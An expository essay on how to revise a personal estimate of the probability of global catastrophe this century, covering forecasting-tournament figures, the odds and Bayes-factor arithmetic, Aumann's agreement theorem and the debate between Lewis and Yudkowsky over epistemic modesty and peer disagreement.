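# Adjusting an estimate of the probability of catastrophe: the modesty argument and the extrapolation of past trends

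## The initial estimate and the arithmetic of changing it

Suppose a person, after some reading and thought, puts the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 30%. They then learn that a respected group of forecasters puts it at 1%, and they notice that humanity has survived every earlier danger. According to the modesty argument, people who know they disagree about a fact should move their probabilities towards each other's, so this person should lower the 30% towards the group's 1%. If they extrapolate, which means inferring the future by assuming that a past pattern continues, they would lower it towards whatever rate of catastrophe the record of survival suggests.

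Philosophers study the modesty argument as part of the theory of disagreement. Insurers and forecasters routinely extrapolate from how often something has happened before. Both methods apply to any risk, including nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, but most published attempts to use them on a global catastrophe concern artificial intelligence (AI), so many of the numbers below are about AI. A person's *initial estimate* is the probability they reach from their own intuition or reasoning, before either correction, and their *adjusted estimate* is the probability they hold afterwards. Both corrections lower the estimate in the example, but they can also raise one. For instance, someone whose initial estimate is 0.1% has a reason to raise it if a well-informed group puts the probability at 5%.

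### What the number is about

Before moving the 30% anywhere, the person has to settle which event it refers to, by what date, and what it takes for granted.

An estimate can depend heavily on whether the event is extinction or catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 9% chance of catastrophe. So the "1%" in the opening example could easily come from people who would give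 9% for the event that the person has in mind. The disagreement would then be between 30% and 9%, which is smaller but still large.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so a few thousand survivors in bunkers would still count as extinction.

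The person can't use a fixed ratio to convert an estimate of the probability of catastrophe into one of extinction, because the ratio varies between risks. In the tables that Rose Hadshar published with the institute, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 54 to 1. For AI they gave 2.13% and 0.38%, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. They evidently thought that a nuclear catastrophe would nearly always leave survivors, and that an AI catastrophe would do so rather less often.

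Permanent loss of control is even harder to compare with the other two. Extinction within a few years kills more than 10% of humanity, so a coherent person gives it a probability no higher than the catastrophe's. Loss of control, to an AI system or to an unremovable tyranny, could happen without anyone dying. It can also accompany either of the other events, but both can happen without it, so a person can consistently think it more likely than a catastrophe or less likely than extinction.

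Writers who want one term for all the irreversible outcomes use "existential catastrophe", but they define it differently. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining it as human extinction, in part because extinction is inevitable eventually. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers the *premature* extinction of intelligent life from Earth and also the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. For a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a definition that a forecaster could in principle check. Jhrosenberg reports it in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts, as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which world output stays under a trillion dollars a year, or population under a million, for at least a million years starting before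 2100. A world where humans are prosperous but permanently powerless meets Bostrom's definition but not this one. Here "existential catastrophe" will mean extinction or a permanent collapse, and "catastrophe" will mean the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

Then the date. If the risk in each year is a constant *r*, the chance of passing *n* years without the event is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the chance of the event is

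$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n.$$

From the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 74 years, so 30% by 2100 corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.48%. Over the 24 years to the end of 2050, the same yearly risk comes to 10.9%, so someone who says 11% by 2050 and someone who says 30% by 2100 may agree completely. Conversely, 30% by 2050 becomes 67% by 2100 if the yearly risk stays constant. Estimates for "this century" can also have different end dates. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates people often set beside the tournament's, used 2120 as his end date and a broader definition of the event, so Hadshar warns against comparing them directly. The extra twenty years alone would raise 30% to 36%.

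An estimate with a fixed end date also ages. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, the constant yearly risk leaves 21% for the remaining fifty years, so the person should by then have let their 30% drift down by nine points without having learned anything about how dangerous a typical year is. (Whether survival also teaches something about the yearly risk itself is a question for extrapolation.)

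The risk may not be constant over time. The superforecasters' October 2022 figures for nuclear catastrophe are roughly consistent with a constant rate. They gave 0.50% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, while a constant rate fitted to the 2030 figure would give 1.7% by 2050 and 4.7% by 2100. For AI, they gave 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, which is about twenty times the 0.1% that a constant rate fitted to the 2030 figure would give. They placed almost all of the danger from AI after 2030. The formula can therefore convert a nuclear estimate from one date to another without much error, but anyone converting an AI estimate first has to say when they expect the danger to come.

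What the estimate takes for granted is the easiest of these things to overlook. After the tournament the institute asked some participants how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225%, with no assumption about AGI, to 1% with it, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The general rule is

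$$P(\text{event}) = P(\text{event}\mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{event}\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A),$$

where *A* is the assumption and the bar means "given". If AI could cause extinction by 2100 only in worlds where AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' two numbers would imply a chance of about 22% that it does, and the experts' a chance of about a third. These are rough inferences, since they divide one median by another and the wording of "extinction" differed slightly between the questions. They do show that a person can have a low estimate because they think the technology distant, while fearing it a good deal more than the bare number suggests.

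Estimates also often rest on hidden assumptions about how people will react. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 45% if governments carry on as they are and 15% if they act firmly, and considers the two equally likely. Their estimate is 30%. A colleague with the same views might answer 45% because they took the question to be about what happens if governments carry on as they are. Neither should adjust their estimate towards the other's, because they answered different questions.

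### Odds, log-odds and Bayes factors

With the event, the date and the assumptions in place, the person can start changing the number. Percentages turn out to be a poor scale for this. The convenient one is odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}.$$

A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43 (a gambler would say 3 to 7). The reason for preferring odds is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which in this form is a single multiplication:

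$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{event})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no event})}.$$

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. It measures how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A factor above 1 raises the odds, a factor below 1 lowers them, and a factor of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant.

Suppose the person finds evidence with a Bayes factor of 0.5, meaning they judge it half as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The odds fall from 0.43 to 0.214, so the probability falls from 30% to 0.214/1.214, or 17.6%. It doesn't fall to 15%, half of 30%, because the factor multiplies odds, not probabilities. Counting cases gives the same result. If 30 of 100 possible worlds are heading for catastrophe, and the evidence turns up in 40% of those and 80% of the other 70, then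 it turns up in 12 dangerous worlds and 56 safe ones. The probability of catastrophe given the evidence is therefore 12/68, or 17.6%.

For small probabilities the mistake hardly shows, since the odds and the probability nearly coincide. For large ones it is serious:

| Starting probability | Odds | Log-odds | After a factor of 0.5 | After a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 | 0.50% | 0.10% |
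| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 0.429 | −0.85 | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 81.8% | 47.4% |

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, turn the multiplication into an addition. A factor of 0.5 subtracts 0.69 from the log-odds wherever one starts, so equal steps on this scale represent equal strengths of evidence. Percentages can hide how large a change is. Going from 30% to 1% is a drop of 29 percentage points, the same as going from 60% to 31%, but the first reduces the odds by a factor of 42 and the second by a factor of 3.3. A person who adopts the forecasters' 1% outright is treating the forecasters' opinion as 42 times likelier in a safe world than in a doomed one, and may want to ask whether they believe that. The midpoint between two estimates also depends on the scale. Between 30% and 1%, it is 15.5% in probabilities and 6.2% in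 log-odds.

Bayes factors can be multiplied together only when each one takes the earlier evidence into account. If two newspapers print the same agency report, the second newspaper's factor is close to 1, because anyone who had read the first would expect the second to carry the report whether or not it was true. Most double counting comes from forgetting this. The factor is also usually a judgement. A person who can only place it between 0.3 and 0.8 should report a range of 11% to 26% rather than 17.6%.

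The scale can also affect the number that people produce. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. The example probabilities that people saw before answering may have caused part of the gap. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed, plausibly, that it would be smaller among experts and superforecasters. A simple precaution is to state an initial estimate both ways, as 30% and as "3 chances in 10", or as 0.1% and as "1 in 1,000", and to distrust it if either feels absurd.

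### Two numbers, kept apart

The person should write down the initial estimate, with the date and the reasons, before looking at what anyone else thinks, and should keep that record after adjusting the estimate. The main reason is that other people may want to use the initial estimate.

Hal Finney (2008), in *Naming Beliefs*, gave the example of guessing how many beans are in a jar. A group does worse when people call out their guesses in turn than when they write them down privately, because the earlier guesses influence the later ones. Finney was taking up a complaint by another commenter, Rolf Nelson, that English has no word for what a person would believe if they ignored other people's disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested "independent impression". The encyclopedia entry *Independent impression* traces the idea from there to Gregory Lewis, whose 2017 essay defending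 epistemic modesty distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". Philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of belief.

Suppose three people who have thought about the question separately arrive at 30%, 10% and 5%, which average 15%. If they speak in turn, each reporting the average of their own view and the reports so far, they report 30%, 20% and 18.3%. An outsider who averages these reports gets 22.8%. The first speaker's opinion gets two-thirds of the weight and the third speaker's gets a ninth, purely because of the order in which they spoke. Each of the later speakers behaved sensibly, but the result is skewed because they gave adjusted estimates to someone who was going to adjust again. The usual advice is therefore to act on the all-things-considered belief, report the impression to anyone who is pooling opinions, and say which of the two one is giving.

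Group figures are seldom pure impressions either. In the tournament the forecasters discussed their numbers in teams, and for questions beyond 2030 the organisers paid them partly for predicting what the other participants would say. This could have brought the answers closer together, but the effect seems to have been small, since Karger and colleagues found that neither the specialists nor the generalists changed the other side's views much in four months of argument.

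An impression in this sense leaves out deference to other people, but it may well include past trends; somebody can think "wars on this scale come about twice a century" without consulting anyone. The initial estimate has to leave out past trends too, because extrapolation is a separate step and the trend would otherwise count twice. The person therefore needs to list what is already in the 30%. It might include an argument about engineered viruses that they have worked through themselves, a half-remembered survey in which experts sounded worried, and a sense that the twentieth century came close to catastrophe. The argument stays in the initial estimate, the survey belongs to the modesty step, and the century's record belongs to extrapolation.

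To take an item out, the person asks what they would have said without it. Suppose their estimate is 30%, but would have been 20% without the survey of experts. The odds are 0.25 without the survey and 0.43 with it, so the survey contributed a Bayes factor of 1.7. The initial estimate is then 20%, and applying the survey once brings it back to 30%. If they start from 30% instead and then "take the experts into account", they apply the 1.7 a second time and arrive at 42%, although they have no new evidence to justify the extra twelve points.

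In a 2009 post described in the *Independent impression* entry, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed a strict rule that an individual impression rests only on evidence one has verified oneself. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but doubted that the line between impression and belief was sharp. He asked which of the two a fact he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia would be. Under the strict rule, hardly anyone has an impression about nuclear arsenals or virology. A looser rule works better here. Other people's reasons may go into the initial estimate if the person understands them and finds them convincing, but the mere fact that those people hold an opinion may not. In doubtful cases, it matters little which step a consideration goes into, as long as it goes into only one.

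People cannot unlearn things on request, so their guess at what they would have said without the survey may be unreliable. A person who suspects that their friends' opinions have shaped their intuition, but cannot say by how much, does best to treat the initial estimate as already partly adjusted and to move it less than they otherwise would when they meet those same opinions again.

### Whether a one-off event has a probability at all

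Some readers will object to the 30% estimate because they hold a frequentist view, on which a probability is the proportion of times that something happens in a long run of similar trials. A radioactive atom has a probability of decaying within the hour because physicists can observe many atoms of the same kind. The twenty-first century happens only once, and either outcome will be compatible with 30%, 3% or 80%. On this view, the estimate describes nothing more than a feeling, and refining it with Bayes factors only adds false precision.

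Subjective Bayesians reply that the number is meant to describe a person's state of belief, not a property of the century. This view goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. One can measure such a belief by asking the person to imagine an urn with 100 balls, some of them red, and to say which is more likely, the catastrophe or drawing a red ball. If the catastrophe seems more likely with 20 red balls and less likely with 40, their probability lies between 20% and 40%. The comparison works even for extinction, where an ordinary bet would be pointless because no winner could collect.

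Beliefs measured in this way have to obey the rules of probability, or the person who holds them can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone values a ticket that pays 100 pounds if there is a war at 30 pounds, and a ticket that pays 100 pounds if there is no war at 80. They will pay 110 pounds for the pair, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so they will lose 10 pounds either way. Bayes' theorem follows from the same rules, so the person is justified in using it on a one-off event.

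The frequentist can accept all of this and still object that consistency is a weak test. Someone at 0.01% and someone at 90% can both be coherent, and comparing their estimates with draws from an urn won't show which of them is being foolish. This objection is fair. The usual answer is to score forecasters over many different one-off events, such as elections and epidemics, and check whether the things they gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. That answer is weak for catastrophes decades away, because no such record exists yet, and Hadshar says the evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts is limited. The objection is also one of the better reasons for adjusting an estimate, because other people's opinions and past frequencies are among the few things outside a person's own head that can bear on it.

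A milder version of the objection is that beliefs come in degrees, but nobody's belief about the year 2100 is as definite as "30%". That seems right for most people. They can use a range instead and apply the arithmetic to both ends. Someone whose estimate is "between 5% and 50%" and who then finds evidence with a Bayes factor of 0.5 should move to between 2.6% and 33%.

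## Why other people's opinions should move the estimate

Suppose two people have thought carefully about the chance of a catastrophe this century, and one puts it at 30% and the other at 5%. They explain their reasons, listen to each other, and still disagree. According to the modesty argument, each should treat the other's continued disagreement as further evidence, move their probability towards the other's, and repeat this until they agree. Each has already taken the other's reasons into account, so the only new evidence is that the other person has heard theirs and remains unconvinced. Yudkowsky put the argument in roughly this form in 2006, in order to attack it.

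It is hard to deny that other people's opinions should sometimes affect our own. A man who thinks the bin collection is on Thursday, but sees on Tuesday morning that all his neighbours have put their bins out, should at least begin to doubt it. Lewis gives this example in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, and goes on to defend the much stronger view that a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one *epistemic peer*, meaning someone as likely as they are to be right on the question, given their information and ability. A person with nine peers would then give their own opinion a tenth of the weight.

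### Aumann's theorem

Much of the argument's prestige comes from a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. A *prior* is the probability a person would give before receiving any information of their own, and a *posterior* is the probability they give afterwards. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann showed that if two people have the same prior, revise it by Bayes' theorem, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal.

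Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the reasoning with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Let *A* be the event that the car is a Ford, and let John's posterior be *a* and Mary's *b*. Let *M* be the set of all possible situations consistent with what is common knowledge between them. John knows more than this. His private information places him in one of several smaller parts of *M*, which do not overlap and together fill it. Since it is common knowledge that his probability is *a*, it has to be *a* in every one of those parts. Averaging over the parts gives

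$$P(A\mid M) = \sum_i P(A\mid M_i)\,P(M_i\mid M) = a\sum_i P(M_i\mid M) = a.$$

Dividing *M* according to what Mary might privately know gives *P*(*A* | *M*) = *b* in the same way. Because the two people have the same prior, *P*(*A* | *M*) is the same for both, so *a* = *b*.

Common knowledge of two people's estimates requires more than each having heard the other's. Suppose someone draws a card at random from nine, numbered 1 to 9, and Ann and Ben want the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. The card is in fact a 1, so Ann says 1/3 and Ben says 1/2. After hearing each other's numbers, neither has a reason to change. But when Ann says 1/3 again, Ben learns that the card is not a 4. If it were, Ann would have known it after hearing his answer, because 4 is the only number in both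 4–6 and 1–4, and she would have given a probability of 1. Ben therefore moves to 1/3.

Ben moved all the way and Ann never moved, so they didn't meet in the middle. Two people can even agree on an estimate that is higher or lower than both of their starting estimates. Hal Finney gave an example in reply to Yudkowsky. Two coins are flipped, the first of which lands heads 60% of the time, while the second is fair. One person sees that the first coin is heads and puts the chance of two heads at 50%. The other sees that the second is heads and puts it at 60%. When they tell each other what they saw, both go to 100%. So the theorem doesn't justify moving towards each other. Yudkowsky stresses that ideal reasoners agree as a by-product of each following the evidence, and that people who set out to agree copy the result without the process that makes it worth having.

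### From ideal reasoners to real ones

Nobody meets Aumann's conditions exactly, and Cowen and Hanson's main contribution is to show how many of them can be loosened. John and Mary don't need to know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge that John's is at least as high as Mary's, the two must be equal. They don't need to be certain that the other is honest or that they heard correctly, because a small chance of a lie or a misunderstanding allows only a small disagreement. They can even be full of biases, provided that some part of each person's mind treats that person's hunches as data to correct, as a sensible chief executive would treat reports from unreliable staff. They also don't need to talk forever. Cowen and Hanson cite Scott Aaronson's result that two ideal reasoners who exchange about a thousand bits have less than a 10% chance of still disagreeing by more than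 10%.

They also describe a test for real arguments. If John says the car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next answer will be above or below three. If she can, John is neglecting information in her answer. People constantly fail this test. Someone who gives a 30% probability of catastrophe to a sceptic who has said 1% can be quite sure that the sceptic's next estimate will be below 30%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, four months of argument left both sides about where they began, which looks like the same failure on a larger scale.

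The assumption of a common prior can't be loosened in this way. Two people with different priors can share all their information and still disagree. Some theorists, including Aumann, hold that only differences in information can justify differences in belief, so rational people always have the same prior. Others regard a prior as something like a taste, which nobody can criticise. Cowen and Hanson avoid the choice by asking whether disagreements are *honest*, meaning consistent with the standards that people apply to others. People readily criticise a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, but they tend to judge themselves favourably. Cowen and Hanson cite one survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their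 field. Genes could hardly give a person opinions about monetary policy, but they could give a person the belief "I reason better than other people". Since people also first meet a subject in different ways, by accident, that one belief could produce endless disagreements. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreement is dishonest in this sense, because people deceive themselves, not because they lie.

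This is plausible as a diagnosis of people in general, but it is harder to apply to a particular dispute. Cowen and Hanson's attempt to measure how few people escape the fault is also weak. They calculate that if one academic in ten thousand were free of it, two million academics with a thousand long conversations each should have produced about ten pairs who no longer disagree on anything where self-flattery matters. They know of no such pairs, but ten pairs among two million people would be easy to miss.

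Unlike John and Mary, a person who reads that the superforecasters put extinction at 1% has no common knowledge of a disagreement with them, because the forecasters have never heard the reader's number. They may also have different priors. Until shown otherwise, one person assumes that civilisation is robust and another that anything radically new is dangerous, and they may never share enough evidence to agree. The theorem therefore doesn't require the reader to adopt the 1%, but the reader still has to explain the difference. Either the forecasters have different information, or they started from different priors, or somebody has made a mistake. A reader who doesn't move their estimate at all is assuming that the mistake isn't their own.

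### Splitting the difference

Lewis builds his case without relying on the theorem. Adam and Beatrice are perfect peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They argue until each knows everything the other thinks relevant. Adam still thinks the probability that it is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice thinks it is 0.4. A third person, Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, hears the two numbers and learns that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he says 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 0.6 as well, because they also know that they are equally reliable, and the right answer shouldn't depend on which of the two a person happens to be.

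The Brier score can be used to check Oliver's choice. It is the squared difference between a probability and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it isn't, and lower scores are better.

| | Adam (0.8) | Beatrice (0.4) | Average of the two scores | Oliver (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tree is an oak | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| It is not an oak | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

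Oliver's score beats the average of Adam's and Beatrice's by 0.04, whatever the tree is. He does worse than whichever of them was closer to the truth, but none of the three can tell beforehand who that will be. Lewis adds that Oliver could profit from the disagreement by buying a ticket from Beatrice for 45 pence that pays a pound if the tree is an oak, and selling an identical one to Adam for 75. He would keep 30 pence whether or not the tree is an oak. This argument is weaker than it seems, because Adam and Beatrice lose money as a pair but each expects to gain from their own bet. If Adam trusts his own eye, he has no reason to mind the joint loss.

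Lewis argues that Adam doesn't throw information away by adopting 0.6, even though he has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't, because Adam's 0.8 already summarises what he made of them. Suppose he averages 0.8 with Beatrice's 0.4 to get 0.6, then moves back towards what the leaves suggest by averaging 0.6 with his own 0.8 again. He gets 0.7, which gives his judgement three-quarters of the weight and Beatrice's one quarter, although the example assumes they are equally good judges. This is the same error as adding a survey to an estimate that already contains it, except that Adam is double-counting his own opinion.

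The argument seems right so far, but Lewis also claims that the midpoint remains the right answer even if Adam and Beatrice can't talk and learn only each other's numbers. That depends on what each of them has seen. Suppose both started at 50%, and Adam then looked only at the leaves and Beatrice only at the bark, with the two kinds of evidence independent of each other. Adam's odds of 4 to 1 mean that the leaves had a Bayes factor of 4, and Beatrice's odds of 2 to 3 mean that the bark had a factor of 2/3. Multiplying these gives odds of 8 to 3, or 73%, well above the midpoint. The symmetry case establishes that peers should give each other's judgement as much weight as their own, but not that they should average their probabilities. The choice of formula needs separate treatment.

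Larger groups have a further advantage, because independent mistakes partly cancel. Lewis compares people to cheap thermometers. If each reading is off by a typical amount σ, the average of *n* independent readings is off by about σ/√*n*, so ten people reduce the error roughly threefold and a hundred reduce it tenfold. Shared mistakes don't cancel, so if half of the variance in each guess comes from a shared error, the average of a hundred guesses still has 71% of one person's typical error, rather than the 10% expected if their errors were independent. People who estimate the risk of catastrophe often read the same few books and know one another, so we can't expect averaging a hundred of their guesses to reduce the error to 10%.

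The 2017 blog post *Epistemic modesty* also describes a puzzle about the number of people who hold opinions. If you believe something at 80% and meet an equally able person who believes it at 20%, symmetry suggests that you should both move to 50%. But billions of other people have opinions too. If you have already allowed for them, one more should hardly matter, and if one person can move you by 30 points, the rest of humanity should move you so far that you could never disagree with a consensus. On the post's own terms, I think the solution depends on the kind of opinion you have encountered.

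An opinion that someone formed privately is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. But if someone has already weighed the same evidence, their opinion is a rival interpretation of all of it, and the symmetry applies again. A sceptic who says "5% by my own lights" should therefore move a person less than an equally able sceptic who says "5%, after taking everyone else into account, including the people you rely on".

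Few real disputes are between equally well-informed people. When others know far more, Lewis thinks a person should give up their own view almost entirely, as someone with a sundial should accept the time from an atomic clock. This advice is sound if people can tell who knows more.

### Who counts as a peer

Yudkowsky objects that people often can tell who is right. He and creationists disagree about the origin of species, and each side can say the same things about the other, but he doesn't accept that this gives him any reason to move towards creationism. He compares the case to dreaming. People who are dreaming usually don't know it, but it doesn't follow that people who are awake should wonder whether they are dreaming. He also cites a customer of the telephone company Verizon who correctly maintained that 0.002 cents was not the same as 0.002 dollars, although several of the company's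 staff insisted, one after another, that it was.

Hanson granted that such cases exist and asked how to identify them. The impression of being in one is a poor guide because people have it far too often, and he would expect the customer to be wrong in most disputes with a telephone company. A participant in the same discussion suggested looking for signs that do not depend on the disputed question. Creationists, for example, know less of the relevant science on average and hold more dubious beliefs on other subjects, and most of the well-informed exceptions grew up under strong social pressure to believe. The Verizon customer could point to his results in mathematics tests. This is a good answer where such signs exist, but it partly concedes Hanson's point, because a person who lacks them is not justified in treating their opponent as a creationist.

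In 2017 Yudkowsky tried to write down the rule that he thought modest people were following. They place themselves in a very broad class, such as "people who believe their own way of reasoning is better than average", and assume they are only as reliable as the average member, whatever else they know. In his example, a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams, so everyone following the rule would put the chance that they are awake now at 67%. The rule fails because it forbids people to use evidence that they have and dreamers lack. He also asked why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. If they are allowed to answer "just no", they have used their own judgement about when to defer, and he asked why he couldn't do the same.

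Lewis doesn't follow that rule, so the example of dreaming doesn't apply to him. He weights people by their knowledge and ability, and he puts the probability that God exists at 10%. He discounts the majority of humanity because believers mostly don't arrive at their belief independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom believe, because believers are more likely to enter that field. The better-informed groups that remain are mostly atheist, but they include enough impressive believers to keep his estimate from going near zero. He gives cold fusion a probability of one in 100,000. These judgements are reasonable, but somebody else could make each of them differently. Lewis admits that there is "no pure 'outside view'" and that everyone has to begin with some opinions about whom to trust.

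Lewis gives an example in which the choice of experts matters a great deal. Someone in the early 1940s wants to know whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful are on the way. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose the right group, the person must already understand that the question is one of physics. Someone who asks about an AI catastrophe today has the same difficulty, since they could consult machine-learning researchers, forecasters, economists or historians of technology. Lewis suggests looking at what happens when the groups talk to each other. If the physicists convince the explosives experts but not the other way round, that favours the physicists' view. If that evidence is also missing, he suggests that a person might use their own understanding to work out which considerations matter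 and how they connect, and defer to others on how much weight to give each one.

A person has to judge who their peers are by things they can check separately from the disputed estimate, such as how much others know, how long they have worked on the problem, how they have done on other questions, and whether they can state the opposing argument in a way its supporters would accept. If someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% concludes that anyone who puts it at 1% must have failed to grasp the danger, then no low estimate can ever count against their own. Someone at 1% can make the same mistake about people at 30%.

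Yudkowsky himself defers in some cases. He and Anna Salamon disagreed over how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they have already spent. He wanted to write a careful lesson plan, and she wanted to improvise with volunteers and see what happened. She listened to his reasons and still disagreed. He overruled her and spent a couple of months on the plan, which failed. Afterwards he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons, because he had learned that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. An outsider who went by reputation would have backed Yudkowsky. He and Lewis therefore differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests, since both defer to people who have earned it. They still disagree about how to treat people of whom they know little except that they are clever, informed and hold a different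 opinion.

### "How are you better?"

People who reject expert opinion usually have an explanation of why the experts are wrong. Lewis responds to all such explanations by asking, "How are you better?" Critics who show that the experts have a fault also need to be free of that fault themselves, and to be more likely to be right after everything else has been taken into account.

Someone might put the risk from AI at 1% and dismiss the higher figures of researchers who study that risk, on the ground that only worried people enter the field. The objection has some force, and Lewis discounts philosophers of religion for the same reason. But people who were never worried stayed out, so the critic's own opinion may be biased in the other direction. Even if it isn't, the researchers have spent years on the subject and may be the better guide despite their bias. If the critic does discredit them,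 the critic should turn to other informed people with no stake in the field before falling back on a personal estimate, and should still raise that estimate if those people also give more than 1%. The same reasoning applies to someone at 30% who dismisses the superforecasters because they earned their reputations on short-range questions. Unless that person has a better record on long-range questions, the objection shows only that neither has an advantage on that point.

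The test settles many disputes. Someone who has studied macroeconomics for a few months and sides with one school has added almost nothing to a field in which people with decades of experience disagree. Someone who has just learned a simple argument against the minimum wage, and finds that a panel of 38 economists is fairly evenly split over its effect on jobs, should suspect that the economists know the argument too. Someone with evidence the experts haven't seen is in a better position, but Lewis points out that they can find out how good it is by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds. Until then, they should hold the view they expect the experts to reach after seeing the evidence, allowing for people's tendency to favor their own ideas.

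The test settles much less where nobody can show that they are better. No group has a record on catastrophes decades away, so much of what "better" ordinarily means is missing. Experts may also disagree among themselves, and then the test gives an amateur reason not to join either camp confidently, but doesn't tell them what probability to assign. Yudkowsky complains more generally that whatever answer he gives, such as that he has studied the psychology of bias and practised correcting for it, someone can reply that a crackpot could say the same. He responds that crackpots can misuse any rule of reasoning, and that a rule designed to restrain them will mostly handicap people who have good answers. He seems right that a good answer to Lewis's question is still good if a crackpot could say the same words, but it has to include something the crackpot lacks, and the speaker's confidence doesn't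 count.

Yudkowsky and Lewis both say that modesty should be judged by its results. Yudkowsky would take it seriously if he saw modest people outperform others. Lewis says that the best-known contrarians he has looked at are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. He concludes that when a good contrarian attacks a consensus, one should become less confident in the consensus without adopting the contrarian's view. Neither offers a count, and the scored records of forecasters are better evidence.

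### What philosophers make of it

Philosophers call this subject peer disagreement. On *conciliatory* views, the best known being Adam Elga's "equal weight view", a peer's disagreement should often make a person much less confident. Christensen (2013) gives the reason in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*. People sometimes misjudge evidence without noticing, and rechecking it doesn't reliably reveal the mistake. A peer's disagreement is a sign that this may have happened, even when it hasn't. On *steadfast* views, a person may often keep their original confidence. Thomas Kelly defended a strong version in 2005, although he accepted even then that people should defer to those clearly better placed than themselves. By 2010 he had moved to a milder position, the total evidence view, on which both the peer's opinion and the original evidence count.

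Suppose the leaves and bark really do support 0.8. On the equal weight view, Adam and Beatrice should both move to 0.6, and they should do the same if the evidence really supported 0.4. It seems odd that the evidence from the tree should make no difference. On the total evidence view, Adam judged correctly and should stay somewhat above 0.6, while Beatrice should come up to join him. That may well be how ideal judges would behave, but it falls short as advice, because Beatrice also believes the evidence is on her side and will stay below 0.6 if she follows the same policy. Christensen objects that such reasoning begs the question, since a person relies on the very judgement in doubt to conclude that the other person made the mistake. The total evidence view is most useful where somebody can recheck the evidence and find, for instance, an arithmetic error or a fact that one side missed, but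 few of the judgements behind an estimate of catastrophe can be checked in this way.

Conciliatory views have an awkward feature of their own. Many able philosophers reject them, so a consistent conciliationist ought to lose confidence in conciliation. Christensen works through the consequences with two characters, Connie and Steadman. Connie is 99% confident in the conciliatory view, and Steadman, whom she regards as her equal, is just as confident in the steadfast one. She conciliates and drops to about 50%. But now she thinks there is an even chance that the steadfast view is right, in which case she should have stayed at 99%. She splits the difference between the two pieces of advice and goes to about 75%. At 75% she again thinks conciliation more likely to be right, so she has moved too far back, and goes down to about 62%. The steps shrink. If *c* is her final confidence, it has to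 satisfy

$$c = 0.5\,c + 0.99\,(1-c),$$

which gives 66%. So the process does settle, although Christensen notices something perverse in it: the more likely Connie thinks the conciliatory view, the lower she is supposed to set her confidence in it.

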